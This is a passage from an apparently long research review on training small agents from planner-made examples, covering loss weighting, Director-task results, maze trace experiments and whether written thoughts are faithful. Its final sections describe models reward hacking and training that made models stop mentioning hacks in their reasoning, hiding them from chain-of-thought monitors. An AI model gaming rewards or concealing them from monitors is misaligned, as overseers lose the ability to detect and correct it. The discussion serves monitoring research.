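GPT-4 reached similar final scores of 91, 59 and 78. Detailed feedback helped Llama more than a bare verdict did, especially in Mystery Blocksworld, where it added 15 points. This suggests that a log of failed preconditions is worth keeping. However, no version of the model was trained on plans and feedback without the written reasoning, so the results don't show how much the reasoning contributed.

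The researchers conclude that the method improves planning across domains. Belcamino and colleagues, who found that using VAL in training didn't help in unseen domains, are more cautious and group the method with those that make plans more executable within a domain. Also, two of the three domains the researchers tested are the same puzzle.

PDDL-Instruct's reasoning is easy to check because it covers only whether an action is valid and what it changes, not why the agent should prefer it. At the start of the two-box world, "I can move right, and then I'll be at +1" is correct, but so is the corresponding sentence about moving left. The method is meant to produce any valid plan, not necessarily the shortest, so it has little need to compare actions. A thought for a local-decision example would need both the validity check and a comparison with the alternatives.

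### How much weight to give thoughts and actions

The simplest way to fine-tune the student is to weight every thought and action token equally in the loss. *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (Kang, Jeong et al., 2025) does this, and leaves out observations because they come from the environment. But thoughts are usually much longer than actions. If a thought has 48 tokens and its action has 2, the action makes up only 4% of the tokens in the loss.

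*GUI-Libra* corrects for this with a weighted loss. Leaving out its separate weight for screen coordinates, the loss for one example is

L = − [log p(c | x) + α log p(a | x, c)] / (|c| + α|a|),

where x is the context, c the thought and a the action, |c| and |a| are their lengths in tokens, and α is the weight of an action token. With α = 2, the action's share in the example above rises from 4% to 7.7%. It would take α = 24 to give the thought and the action equal shares.

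The researchers used a weight of 2 for most action tokens and 4 for coordinates, because long thoughts had made their models worse at clicking in the right place. With ordinary fine-tuning, a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons before acting located screen elements with 79.0% accuracy. Mixing in copies of the examples without thoughts raised this to 81.4%, and adding the weights raised it to 83.4%.

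Other methods also give the action more weight. *ANCHOR* (2026) sums two losses, one on the thought and action together and one on the action given the thought. For a thought c and an action a, log p(c, a) = log p(c) + log p(a | c), so this counts every action token twice. *MAGA* (2026) sets the weights according to the student's mistakes. If the student chooses the right type of action but gets the details wrong, such as where to click, the whole action gets more weight. If the type is wrong, only the type gets more weight and the details get none. Hu and Clune instead gave the loss on thoughts twice the weight of the loss on actions.

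The exact ratio may not matter much. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Agent Distillation for Large Language Model Agents*, varied it for a 340-million-parameter student on ALFWorld:

| Weight of thoughts : actions | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 53.4% |
| 2 : 1 | 56.1% |
| 1 : 1 | 56.3% |
| 0.5 : 1 | 55.8% |
| 0 : 1 | 52.7% |

Training on both thoughts and actions was better than training on either alone, but the three mixtures scored within half a point of each other. Another table in the same study lists 52.7% for thoughts alone and 49.5% for actions alone, in what appear to be the same settings, so differences of half a point mean little.

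Extra weight on the action also can't correct a decision that the student has already made in its thought. Suppose half of the examples in the two-box world begin with "The key is in the right box, so I go right" and the other half with the same sentence about the left. The student can't predict which box the thought will name, so it has a loss of 0.69 there. Once the thought names the box, the action is almost certain and its loss is close to zero, so multiplying that loss by 2 or by 24 changes very little. The results of *GUI-Libra* are consistent with this, because a thought can determine which button to click but usually not its exact coordinates. In a planner's examples, the actions are short and the thoughts often state them, so correcting the thoughts or including some examples without them should matter more than adding weight to the action.

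## Testing whether the examples help

Annese and colleagues made the only direct comparison of the three kinds of example. They put the examples in o3-mini's prompt and didn't change any weights, so their results apply only to prompting.

### The Director task

Psychologists devised the Director task to test whether people use what they know about someone else's view. A director and a participant sit on opposite sides of a grid of slots, and the director can't see into some of them. If the director asks for "the small candle" and the smallest candle is in one of those slots, the participant should take the smallest one that both can see. Even adults sometimes reach for the one the director can't see.

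In the household version, o3-mini plays both the Director and the Matcher. The Director stays in one place, asks for an object and answers questions. The Matcher can move, open containers, take objects and ask questions. Most scenarios have two objects that fit the request, such as a gold shirt and a silver one, and only one is the target. The last two columns below show in how many of five trials the first object the Matcher took was the target.

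| Scenario | Who sees what | Matcher's position | Planner's steps (questions) | No examples | Range over six example sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | both see both objects, and the Director names the target explicitly | far from both | 2 (0) | 5 | 5 |
| Persp | the Matcher sees both, the Director only the target | close to both | 1 (0) | 5 | 5 |
| Near | both see both | close to the target | 2 (1) | 5 | 5 |
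| Hidden | only the Director sees the target, and there is no second object | far from the target | 2 (0) | 5 | 5 |
| Distractor | the Matcher sees only the wrong object, the Director the target | close to the wrong object | 2 (0) | 2 | 0–2 |
| Far | both see both | close to the wrong object | 3 (1) | 1 | 0 |
| Not That | the Matcher sees only the wrong object, the Director both | close to the wrong object | 3 (1) | 0 | 0–1 |

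For each scenario, the Matcher's prompt contained examples from the other six scenarios. Annese and colleagues made each of the three kinds of examples twice, once from plans with questions and once from plans without, which gave six example sets. With a control that had no examples, there were seven conditions and 245 trials.

### The results in whole trials

With only 35 trials per condition, counts are easier to judge than percentages and averages:

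| Examples in the prompt | Correct first takes | Steps | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 109 | 32 |
| Goal-directed | 21 | 114 | 35 |
| Goal-directed, with questions | 22 | 114 | 36 |
| Information-seeking | 21 | 112 | 34 |
| Information-seeking, with questions | 22 | 112 | 34 |
| Local-decision | 22 | 104 | 29 |
| Local-decision, with questions | 22 | 114 | 37 |

No set of examples led to more correct first takes than the control. The agent did best with the local-decision examples without questions, averaging 2.97 steps and 0.83 questions per trial, against 3.11 and 0.91 with the control. Over 35 trials, that is 5 fewer steps and 3 fewer questions. All 5 steps come from one scenario, Not That, where the average fell from 5.8 to 4.8. With each of the other five sets, the agent took more steps and asked more questions than with the control. It asked the most questions with the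 other set of local-decision examples.

The planner averaged 2.14 steps and 0.43 questions, but it isn't a fair benchmark because it has the target's location from the start. In Near, the Matcher beat the planner by taking the adjacent object in one step, without asking the question in the planner's plan, and it was right every time. In Far, where the adjacent object was the wrong one, the Matcher's first take was wrong in all 30 trials with examples.

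### Where the control came from

The control may reuse runs from an earlier paper, *PerspAct*, in which Patania and colleagues tested o3-mini on the same seven scenarios without examples, also with five trials each. Subtracting one step and one question from each of their averages for the ReAct agent gives the control's averages in all seven scenarios, down to the decimal. Most likely, both papers report the same runs and count the opening exchange differently. The first takes also match, except in Far, where *PerspAct* reports none correct and the later paper reports one in five.

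Reusing a control is risky because a model's behaviour can vary between sessions. In *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave the same models the same prompt in several batches, and for one model the rate of one kind of error varied by up to 8.1 percentage points. That is larger than the 5.7-point gap between 21 and 23 correct first takes out of 35.

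*PerspAct* also includes an agent that acts without writing thoughts, which helps show how much the thoughts contribute. Adding thoughts raised correct first takes from 20 to 22 out of 35, with both extra successes in Distractor. It also saved 4 steps and 1 question in total. If thoughts make so little difference here, examples of better thoughts can't help much.

### Why the examples changed so little

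Annese and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that o3-mini treats questions as having almost no cost, so it keeps "playing safe" regardless of the examples. The other is that a list of actions doesn't show the reasoning about costs behind them. They say the model falls back on a simple rule of choosing the closest match and asking if unsure.

The rule fits the data better than the idea that questions carry no penalty. Without a penalty, the Matcher should ask in Near, where it sees two objects that fit the request and can't tell which one the Director means, but it asked no questions there in any of the 35 trials. In Far, it asked between one and two questions per trial on average. It evidently asked them after taking the wrong object, since the answer would otherwise have led it to the right one, so its main fault was asking too late.

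The rule also explains Hidden, where Annese and colleagues' table shows 100% correct first takes in every condition. With no matching object in view, the Matcher had nothing to grab, so it asked. In their discussion, however, they group Hidden with Distractor and Not That as scenarios in which accuracy dropped sharply, and they attribute the drop to the agent having to imagine what only the Director can see. Only Persp clearly requires more than the rule, because the Matcher was close to both objects and still took the one the Director could see.

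Asking late may even be sensible if only steps count. Suppose the nearer object is the target half of the time, as it is across Near and Far. An agent that asks first needs 2 steps in Near (ask, take) and 3 in Far (ask, move, take), for an average of 2.5. An agent that grabs the nearer object needs 1 step in Near. In Far it needs 3 if it goes straight to the other object after its mistake, or 4 if it must first put the wrong one back. Its average is therefore 2 or 2.5, so asking first is never better. In general, if a question costs q and a wrong take costs w, asking first pays only when

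q < w/2.

Here q is 1 and w is 1 or 2. Examples that show the agent asking first make sense only if a wrong take does harm beyond the steps it wastes, as it would if the Matcher handed someone the wrong medicine.

On a set of ambiguous questions, the agent in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* sometimes answered and let the user correct it instead of asking again. At its best, it scored 0.57 for correctness with 3.6 clarifications, counting both questions and corrections, while a rival method that kept asking scored 0.58 with 6.9.

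A ceiling effect is one of several simpler explanations that could also account for the lack of improvement. In Base, Persp, Near and Hidden, first takes were already perfect without examples, so only 15 of the 35 trials could show an improvement in accuracy. The averages for steps and questions in these four scenarios were also identical in all seven conditions, so repeating each scenario five times added almost no information.

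The sample was also so small that a moderate benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. The control was correct in 3 of the 15 trials that left room for improvement. A set of examples would have needed 10 correct to differ from the control at the usual 5% level (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). If examples had raised accuracy from 40% to 60%, a comparison with 15 trials per condition would have had about a one-in-five chance of detecting the improvement.

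A third possibility is that a capable model may take little from examples in its prompt. When Far was the test scenario, the sets with questions should have included the planner's solution to Near, a very similar situation in which the agent asks before it takes anything. The Matcher still took the wrong object first in all 15 trials. When Near was the test scenario, the Matcher had an example from Far and asked nothing. This looks more like a failure to use the examples at all than a failure to understand the cost of questions. It agrees with Nie and colleagues' bandit experiments, where the larger of two Gemini models did worse with examples in its prompt than without.

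These explanations are compatible, and the data can't distinguish between them. Patania and colleagues add that the Matcher may not be solely responsible for some of the errors. In Distractor, the Director fails to adapt its request to what the Matcher can see, and in Not That, taking the only matching object in view is arguably reasonable.

### How much the content of thoughts matters

Research on ReAct also gives reason to doubt that better thoughts in a prompt would lead to better actions. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, the published version of *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, took the two standard examples for each type of ALFWorld task and altered them in various ways. These are the percentages of household tasks that four models, all now old, completed:

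| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions without thoughts | 34.3 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| Standard ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Shortest possible plans | 20.1 | 39.5 | 53.3 | 43.3 |
| Both examples from another type of task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

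The placebo was a stock instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step. Two of the models did slightly better with it than with real thoughts, and GPT-4 did far better with no thoughts. But the content of the thoughts seemed to matter for Claude, whose score fell from 56.6% with real thoughts to 30.0% with the placebo. With 60 tasks per condition, that drop is too large to attribute to chance. So the results refute the idea that thoughts generally help, though they may still help in some cases.

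The examples in the row for the shortest plans are the closest to a planner's goal-directed examples. In them, the agent goes directly to the right place, as if it could see everything. Three models did worse with these examples than with ones that include some searching, as the imitation gap would lead us to expect. GPT-4 did twice as well with them, so the effect isn't consistent.

The change in the last row has by far the largest effect. All the household tasks share the same actions, yet examples of the wrong task type reduced every model's success rate to single digits. Even an example that contained the solution could fail to help. Heating an object includes putting it somewhere, but GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate on a plain putting task fell from 18% to 0% when it was given heating examples.

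Annese and colleagues' Matcher always had examples from other scenarios and didn't collapse like this, presumably because o3-mini could do the task without any. A model may copy examples too closely if it needs them to do the task, or ignore them if it doesn't. Testing only one model could therefore miss a benefit that a weaker or stronger model would show.

### Newer models on similar tasks

Experiments from 2026 used much newer models but did not test examples from a planner. They showed that having a model write about the other person's view can change its action in either direction.

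Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, tested nine models on pictures of coloured blocks in which a partition hid one block from a director. When they asked only which block to move, 12.0% of the answers were correct. Accuracy rose to 59.3% when they first asked, in the same prompt, which blocks the director could see. GPT-5.5 went from 0 to 10 correct out of 12 scenes.

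Guo and colleagues found the opposite with a similar design and 160 scenes. Six GPT models chose the hidden block 12 to 88 percentage points more often when first asked what the director could see, even though they mostly reported the director's view correctly. Without that question, five of the six chose the hidden block in at most 7% of their replies.

Qwen3.8-27B's reasoning best shows why. The share of its reasoning texts that looked for the largest block in the model's own view rose from 12% to 39%. After dealing with the director's view in the first question, the model seems to have read the second as a question about its own view. The errors nearly disappeared when the prompt stated that the director didn't know about the hidden blocks and so couldn't be referring to them.

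The two studies used different scenes, labels and wording, and Guo and colleagues can't say which difference explains the conflict. Their result suggests a risk in writing example thoughts that begin by listing what the Director can see. Such a thought is accurate and seems helpful, but it might lead the student to ignore the Director's view when it acts.

Newer models also still have trouble obtaining information through questions. Wang and Rambow (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, had a Matcher identify pictures of dogs, baskets and abstract shapes from a Director's descriptions. These are the percentages of correct choices by the two strongest models:

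| What the Matcher receives | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Full description, no questions allowed | 65.8 | 87.5 |
| Full description, questions allowed | 69.5 | 89.9 |
| One vague detail, questions allowed | 71.4 | 89.0 |
| Nothing but answers to yes-or-no questions | 59.7 | 56.7 |

Both models could fill in a vague description by asking questions, but they did much worse when they had to get all the information that way. Part of that drop may come from the restriction to yes-or-no answers. Gemini asked more questions than GPT-5.5 but had fewer correct results in the last row.

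Models also don't reliably ask questions when there is no penalty for asking. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the agent's task description with "xxxx" and gave it a way to ask for clarification. Agents often kept acting anyway, based on the history and what they could currently observe. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that 72% of first questions came between a quarter and halfway through the agent's work, so asking late, as o3-mini did in Far, isn't limited to one old model. In the same study, GPT-5.2 asked far more often than Claude but succeeded in only 3% of sessions, compared with Claude's 11%.

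For the best models, some versions of the Director task may now be too easy to measure any benefit from examples. In Guo and colleagues' main test, GPT-6 Astra chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies, even with the question that misled the other models. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, by Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, used a different kind of test, in which models had to move objects and direct characters between rooms to give a character a specific belief. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants.

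### A test that could decide

A better test would compare prompting and fine-tuning on the same open-weight model. For each of the three kinds of example, it would need five versions:

| Version | What the student receives |
|---|---|
| Actions only, same examples | the sequences without thoughts |
| Actions only, same length | more sequences, up to the token count of the versions with thoughts |
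| Shuffled thoughts | each action with a thought from another example that has the same type of action |
| Matched thoughts | each action with its own thought |
| Matched thoughts with costs | the same, with the expected cost of each option written out |

The test includes two action-only versions because thoughts take up most of the text. At the earlier figures of 48 tokens per thought and 2 per action, 50,000 tokens is enough for 1,000 steps with thoughts or 25,000 without. If the version with thoughts scored below the longer action-only version but above the shorter one, that would mean thoughts help, but more actions would help more.

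Shuffled thoughts have the same vocabulary and length as matched ones but don't explain the actions they accompany. If they help as much as matched thoughts, the student is benefiting from the format or the extra text, as in some of Bhambri and colleagues' placebo results. If only the examples with written costs help, that would support Annese and colleagues' view that plain action lists leave out information the student needs.

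**Number of trials.** To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% level, each arm (one version under one method) needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials. For 40% against 60%, this is 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 95. Telling 50% from 60% takes about 385, and a difference as small as that between 22 and 23 correct out of 35 would take about 4,400. These figures are for a single comparison. If the researchers plan six and divide the 5% level among them, 95 becomes 146.

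The trials should use 95 different layouts rather than 19 layouts repeated five times. If the model does the same thing in every repetition, as the Matcher seems to have done in four scenarios, five trials provide no more information than one. Guo and colleagues repeated each scene five times, but they had 160 scenes and accounted for the repetition in their margins of error. They also compared conditions only within the same batch, using prompts that were identical except for the part under test. A test of planner examples should do the same, with every arm, including the control, tested on the same layouts.

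Five versions of each of three kinds of example give 15 prompted arms and 15 fine-tuned arms. Adding one shared control makes 31 arms and 2,945 trials in each test domain. Fine-tuning results can vary a lot between training runs, so three runs for each fine-tuned arm would be better, raising the total to 5,795 trials per domain. The tasks are short (Patania and colleagues capped theirs at 15 steps), so this is feasible with a small model.

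**Scenarios.** The tests should use layouts that the model solves about 20% to 80% of the time in a pilot run without examples, so that scores have room to rise or fall. The nearer object should be the target in half of them, so that an agent can't score well by always grabbing the nearer one. Some tests should use new layouts in the household, and others an entirely new domain, such as a warehouse where a foreman asks for a crate. All seven of Annese and colleagues' scenarios share the same household and actions. Belcamino and colleagues' fine-tuned model solved most new problems in familiar domains but none in unfamiliar ones.

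The prompt should state the point penalties for a question and a wrong take, and these should vary between trials. Suppose an agent must choose between two equally likely objects, and the penalty for a question is 1. If the penalty for a wrong take is 10, the agent should ask, because guessing would lose 5 points on average. If it is only 1, the agent should guess, because the average loss falls to 0.5. A student that has learned to weigh the penalties would switch from asking to guessing, while a model that ignores the penalty for questions would ask in both cases and one that follows the grab-first rule would ask in neither.

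The number of questions is an imperfect measure of the user's effort, because some questions are harder to answer than others. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Xuanming Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a penalty for questions that are hard to read or not worth asking. When two conversations had the same number of questions, this measure agreed with human annotators 75% of the time about which had taken more effort. Limiting eight models to between one and three questions reduced the user's measured effort by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the reward the models earned with unlimited questions.

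Deng and colleagues likewise found that allowing some questions improved an agent's success but allowing too many reduced it, apparently because the extra exchanges distracted the agent. The test should therefore report success, wrong takes and the number of questions separately, alongside a combined score. Otherwise, examples that only made the agent ask less could appear to have taught it when to ask.

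## Whether the thoughts describe the model's own reasoning

A thought is faithful only if it describes what determines the student's action after training. It could instead describe the planner's computation or give the annotator's account of why an action is good. So a thought can be true, sensible and free of hidden facts, and still have nothing to do with why the student acts as it does.

Any one of the three can be right while the other two are wrong, as these thoughts from different students in the two-box world show:

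| Thought | What the student's action depends on | True of the planner? | Good reason for the agent? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Moving right has a total cost of 4 and moving left has 6, so I move right." | a habit of starting to the right | yes, if the key is on the right | no, it uses a hidden fact | no |
| "The left box is empty, so the key must be in the right one." | a habit of walking to any closed box | no, the planner always had the key's location | yes | no |
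| "The left box is closer, so I'll try it first." | the distance to each box | no | no, asking is better | yes |

The second student's habit is the hardest to detect. In the two-box world its thought is always true and its action always correct, so reading its text would reveal no fault. The habit would show only in a new situation, such as a world with three boxes and a note giving the key's location, where the student would still walk to the nearest closed box.

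When the written text records a whole search, a program can at least check whether the search follows the rules of the algorithm it imitates, a property called trace validity. This makes A* traces useful for controlled experiments on how written reasoning affects a model.

### Traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells. They made one dataset with Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops, and another with Lehnert and colleagues' method, which scatters walls at random. Each training text contained a maze, an A* trace in the create-and-close notation, and the plan.

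Their checker replays a trace with its own open and closed lists. It rejects the trace at the first error, such as creating a state inside a wall or closing a state that isn't on the open list. It also rejects the trace if the plan differs from the path the trace leads to.

They then made a second version of each dataset, in which every maze had the trace of some other maze but kept its own correct plan. These are the percentages of test mazes that each model solved:

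| Training mazes | Training text | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Plans only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | Correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | Swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

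The first three kinds of test maze have no loops, while the caves have open chambers and looping corridors. For the model trained on Wilson mazes, traces swapped in from the wrong maze were about as useful as correct ones, except in the unfamiliar caves, where the model with swapped traces solved 11.7% and the one with correct traces solved none. For the model trained on random walls, swapped traces were better on every kind of test maze, by 33 points both in the caves and on random-wall mazes. In a second training run with different starting weights, the gap on random-wall mazes was 22 points.

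The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. Their traces described some other maze, so their plans can't have come from the traces' content. The models must have worked out the plans from the description of the maze they were given, and writing the traces presumably gave them more computation to do so.

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the traces' consistency matters more than their meaning. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes, they swapped only some of the traces. Accuracy fell to 64.7% with a quarter swapped and 60.0% with three quarters, but recovered when they swapped them all. This may be because a model trained on mixed data can neither rely on its traces nor learn to ignore them.

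### What trace validity leaves open

These results show that a trace can raise accuracy without meaning anything, but not that a model trained on correct traces ignores them. When the Wilson model solved a Wilson maze, its trace was valid more than 97% of the time. When the other model solved its own kind of maze, its trace was valid 81% of the time.

Validity is also an imperfect guide to faithfulness. The checker rejects a trace of several thousand tokens for a single error, which may have made no difference, and a model could write a perfect trace without using it. Mismatches between trace and plan are more direct evidence of unfaithfulness. In 8.2% of the Wilson model's responses across all five kinds of maze, the trace followed the rules but led to a different plan from the one the model gave. Some of these mismatches may be copying errors like the ones Kang and colleagues found in Sokoban.

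Valmeekam and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to all four models that write traces, using a method that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces the better ones. The table gives results on each model's own kind of maze, before and after:

| Training mazes | Traces | Mazes solved | Valid traces among correct plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
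| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

Accuracy rose in every case, but trace validity fell by almost half in the one model where it had room to fall and stayed high in the other. A reward that depends only on the plan does nothing to keep the trace valid. A student that starts with well-checked thoughts could therefore lose the connection between its thoughts and actions if later training rewards only success.

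Trace length is also a poor sign of how hard the model had to work. The rank correlation between the lengths of the Wilson model's traces and A*'s was 0.98 on Wilson mazes but 0.02 on mazes with random walls. Given 100 grids with no walls between start and goal, the model solved only 5 and often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

### Do pretrained models behave the same way?

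All these models had seen nothing but mazes. A pretrained language model already has uses for the words in a trace, so it may learn differently. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A* traces written as English sentences:

| Training text | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
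| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

The paper describes these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, because the model trained on swapped traces did far better than the original Qwen, which solved 1.3% of Wilson mazes. But the model trained only on plans improved just as much. Correct traces beat swapped ones on all five kinds of maze, by almost 23 points on depth-first mazes, and swapped traces were worse than no traces on four of the five. The benefit of meaningless traces seems to have disappeared, which may be because Qwen could solve familiar mazes without a trace, perhaps from seeing similar puzzles in its pretraining data.

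A companion study, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, fine-tuned pretrained models to answer questions about a text. A fixed rule wrote a trace with two steps for each question, first naming the type of question and then quoting the relevant facts. In the incorrect version, both steps were wrong but the answer was still right. These are the percentages of correct answers:

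| Questions about | Model | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping events | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Overlapping events | Llama 3.2 1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Overlapping events | Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Web searches | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Web searches | Llama 3.2 1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Simple stories | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
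| Simple stories | Llama 3.2 1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Correct traces were better than incorrect ones in four rows and worse in three. But correct traces beat training on answers alone in only two rows, so the models mostly didn't need a trace for these questions. That makes it less surprising that incorrect traces did little harm.

Bhambri and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate four kinds of trace, 25 per kind. Fine-tuning on the long, rambling traces of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models they tried. Raters gave these traces 3.31 out of 5 for helping them understand why the model reached its answer, and 4.65 for mental demand. The short rule-written traces scored 4.86 for understanding and 2.31 for mental demand, but were the worst for training.

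Readers could only judge how convincing a text looked. The texts they found most helpful for understanding the model came from a fixed rule, so those texts didn't record any model's reasoning. Someone who reads a planner's examples and finds the thoughts clear is likewise judging only how convincing they look.

### Lookahead that doesn't change the move

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies reasoning that models write in their own words while playing a game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 rows and 9 columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. Chen and colleagues collected 9,696 reasoning texts from 14 models and had GPT-5 turn each one into a search tree, which included the moves considered in the text and the replies expected. In a check on 140 texts, GPT-5's trees closely matched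 trees a person had extracted by hand.

They then looked for the rule that best predicted each model's move from its tree. Every rule used the same kind of formula h to score a position, counting things like two or three pieces in a row for each side. The value of a position was

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ × (the value passed up from the positions after s),

where the value passed up is the highest if the model moves next and the lowest if the opponent does. With γ = 1, only the ends of the written lines of play count. With γ = 0, the rule is myopic, which means it scores the board right after the candidate move and ignores everything later.

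The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full tree for all 13 models with enough data. When the two rules disagreed and one was right, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full tree 512 times. When Chen and colleagues fitted γ to the data, it was near zero for every model. With a more general scoring formula, it was still zero for 10 models but between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three.

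Part of this advantage could come from how the trees are built. If a model writes out the opponent's replies mostly for the moves it takes seriously, the full-tree rule scores those moves after a reply and the others before one. The moves with replies then tend to look worse than they are. The myopic rule avoids this because it scores every candidate at the same point.

Deleting parts of the reasoning is a more direct test. For three models, Chen and colleagues cut passages from the text, gave the rest back to the model and had it choose again. These are the percentages of turns on which the move changed:

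| What they removed | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final decision, plus everything about the chosen move | 32.0 | 38.8 | 60.2 |
| The final decision, plus everything about the most discussed other move | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| As in the first row, but with passages that mention only the model's own next move put back | 4.1 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The text clearly affected the model's choice of move, since removing the discussion of the chosen move often changed the choice and removing the discussion of a rejected move hardly ever did. But putting back only the passages about the immediate move was almost enough to restore the original choice. Adding the passages about the opponent's replies made little further difference.

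Even so, the lookahead may have influenced the sentences that followed it. The model might have written "this move looks strong" because of the lookahead, even though that sentence mentions only the immediate move. Putting the sentence back would then restore the conclusion without the analysis. Ruling this out would require deleting the lookahead and having the model write everything after it again.

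The study suggests that a student trained on planner-made examples could learn to write out a search without learning to use its deeper parts. A local-decision example keeps the comparison between immediate actions, which is what seemed to matter for these models. But the right immediate action sometimes depends on what happens several steps later.

### When a model needs to write its steps down

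The best argument for taking written reasoning seriously comes from research on monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that a model may write its reasoning down because it needs to or only because it tends to.

In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models, information passes upward through a fixed number of layers for each token. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer again only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) starts from earlier findings that written reasoning becomes a necessary part of the computation when a task is hard enough.

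This doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text. The maze models trained on swapped traces needed their traces, since accuracy without any was only 10%, but a reader would have learned nothing about the maze from them. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could use words with meanings that people can't decode. They expect pretrained models to keep using language much as people do, because these models learned it from human text. That reason doesn't apply to the maze models, which were trained from scratch. The results for Qwen3-8B, where meaningful traces worked better, are compatible with this view.

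The argument from necessity is weak for short tasks. Annese and colleagues' household tasks take one to three actions, and the same model did almost as well without writing thoughts. If a student can choose its action without a thought, the thought may only explain a decision it would have made anyway. In a task with twenty drawers, different probabilities and a penalty for each question, the student might have to write down intermediate results to compare its options, so its thoughts are more likely to be faithful.

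### Reading thoughts to catch misbehaviour

Some developers use a second program to read an agent's thoughts and flag signs of harmful intent before the agent acts. Korbak and colleagues argue that this can work even if the thoughts don't fully describe the agent's reasoning. For example, models that exploit a flaw in how a test is scored have written "Let's hack". A monitor that catches some of these cases is useful, but a thought with nothing suspicious in it is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

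Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to treating these texts as reasoning. They report an experiment in which showing people a trace or a summary made them more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. They recommend checking the solution itself. They distinguish thoughts from an agent's calls to outside tools, which have effects in the world and therefore a meaning that doesn't depend on the model. In a practice environment, a simulator can check every action. Distillation is meant for settings without a formal model, where such checks are harder and a monitor may have to rely mainly on the thoughts.

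Fine-tuning a model on written thoughts could make its own thoughts less useful for this purpose. Korbak and colleagues warn that training directly on the content of reasoning may make it less faithful, although they think it could also teach safer ways of reasoning. The imitation loss rewards a student for writing what the annotator wrote, whatever the student's action depends on. A student that walks to any closed box, like the one in the earlier table, can therefore have the same low loss as one that infers where the key is. Checking the annotator's thoughts carefully doesn't help, because both students learn to copy the same convincing text.

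Training pressure on a model's written reasoning can also hide problems. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run that applied such pressure directly. Hacking-related terms fell by 61%, while the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Training can also strengthen the connection between thoughts and actions. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, sample several pairs of thoughts and outputs for the same prompt. They reward a thought if it makes its own output more likely than the other thoughts do:

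r = (1/|o|) × [log p(o | x, z) − log(average of p(o | x, z′) over all the sampled thoughts z′)].

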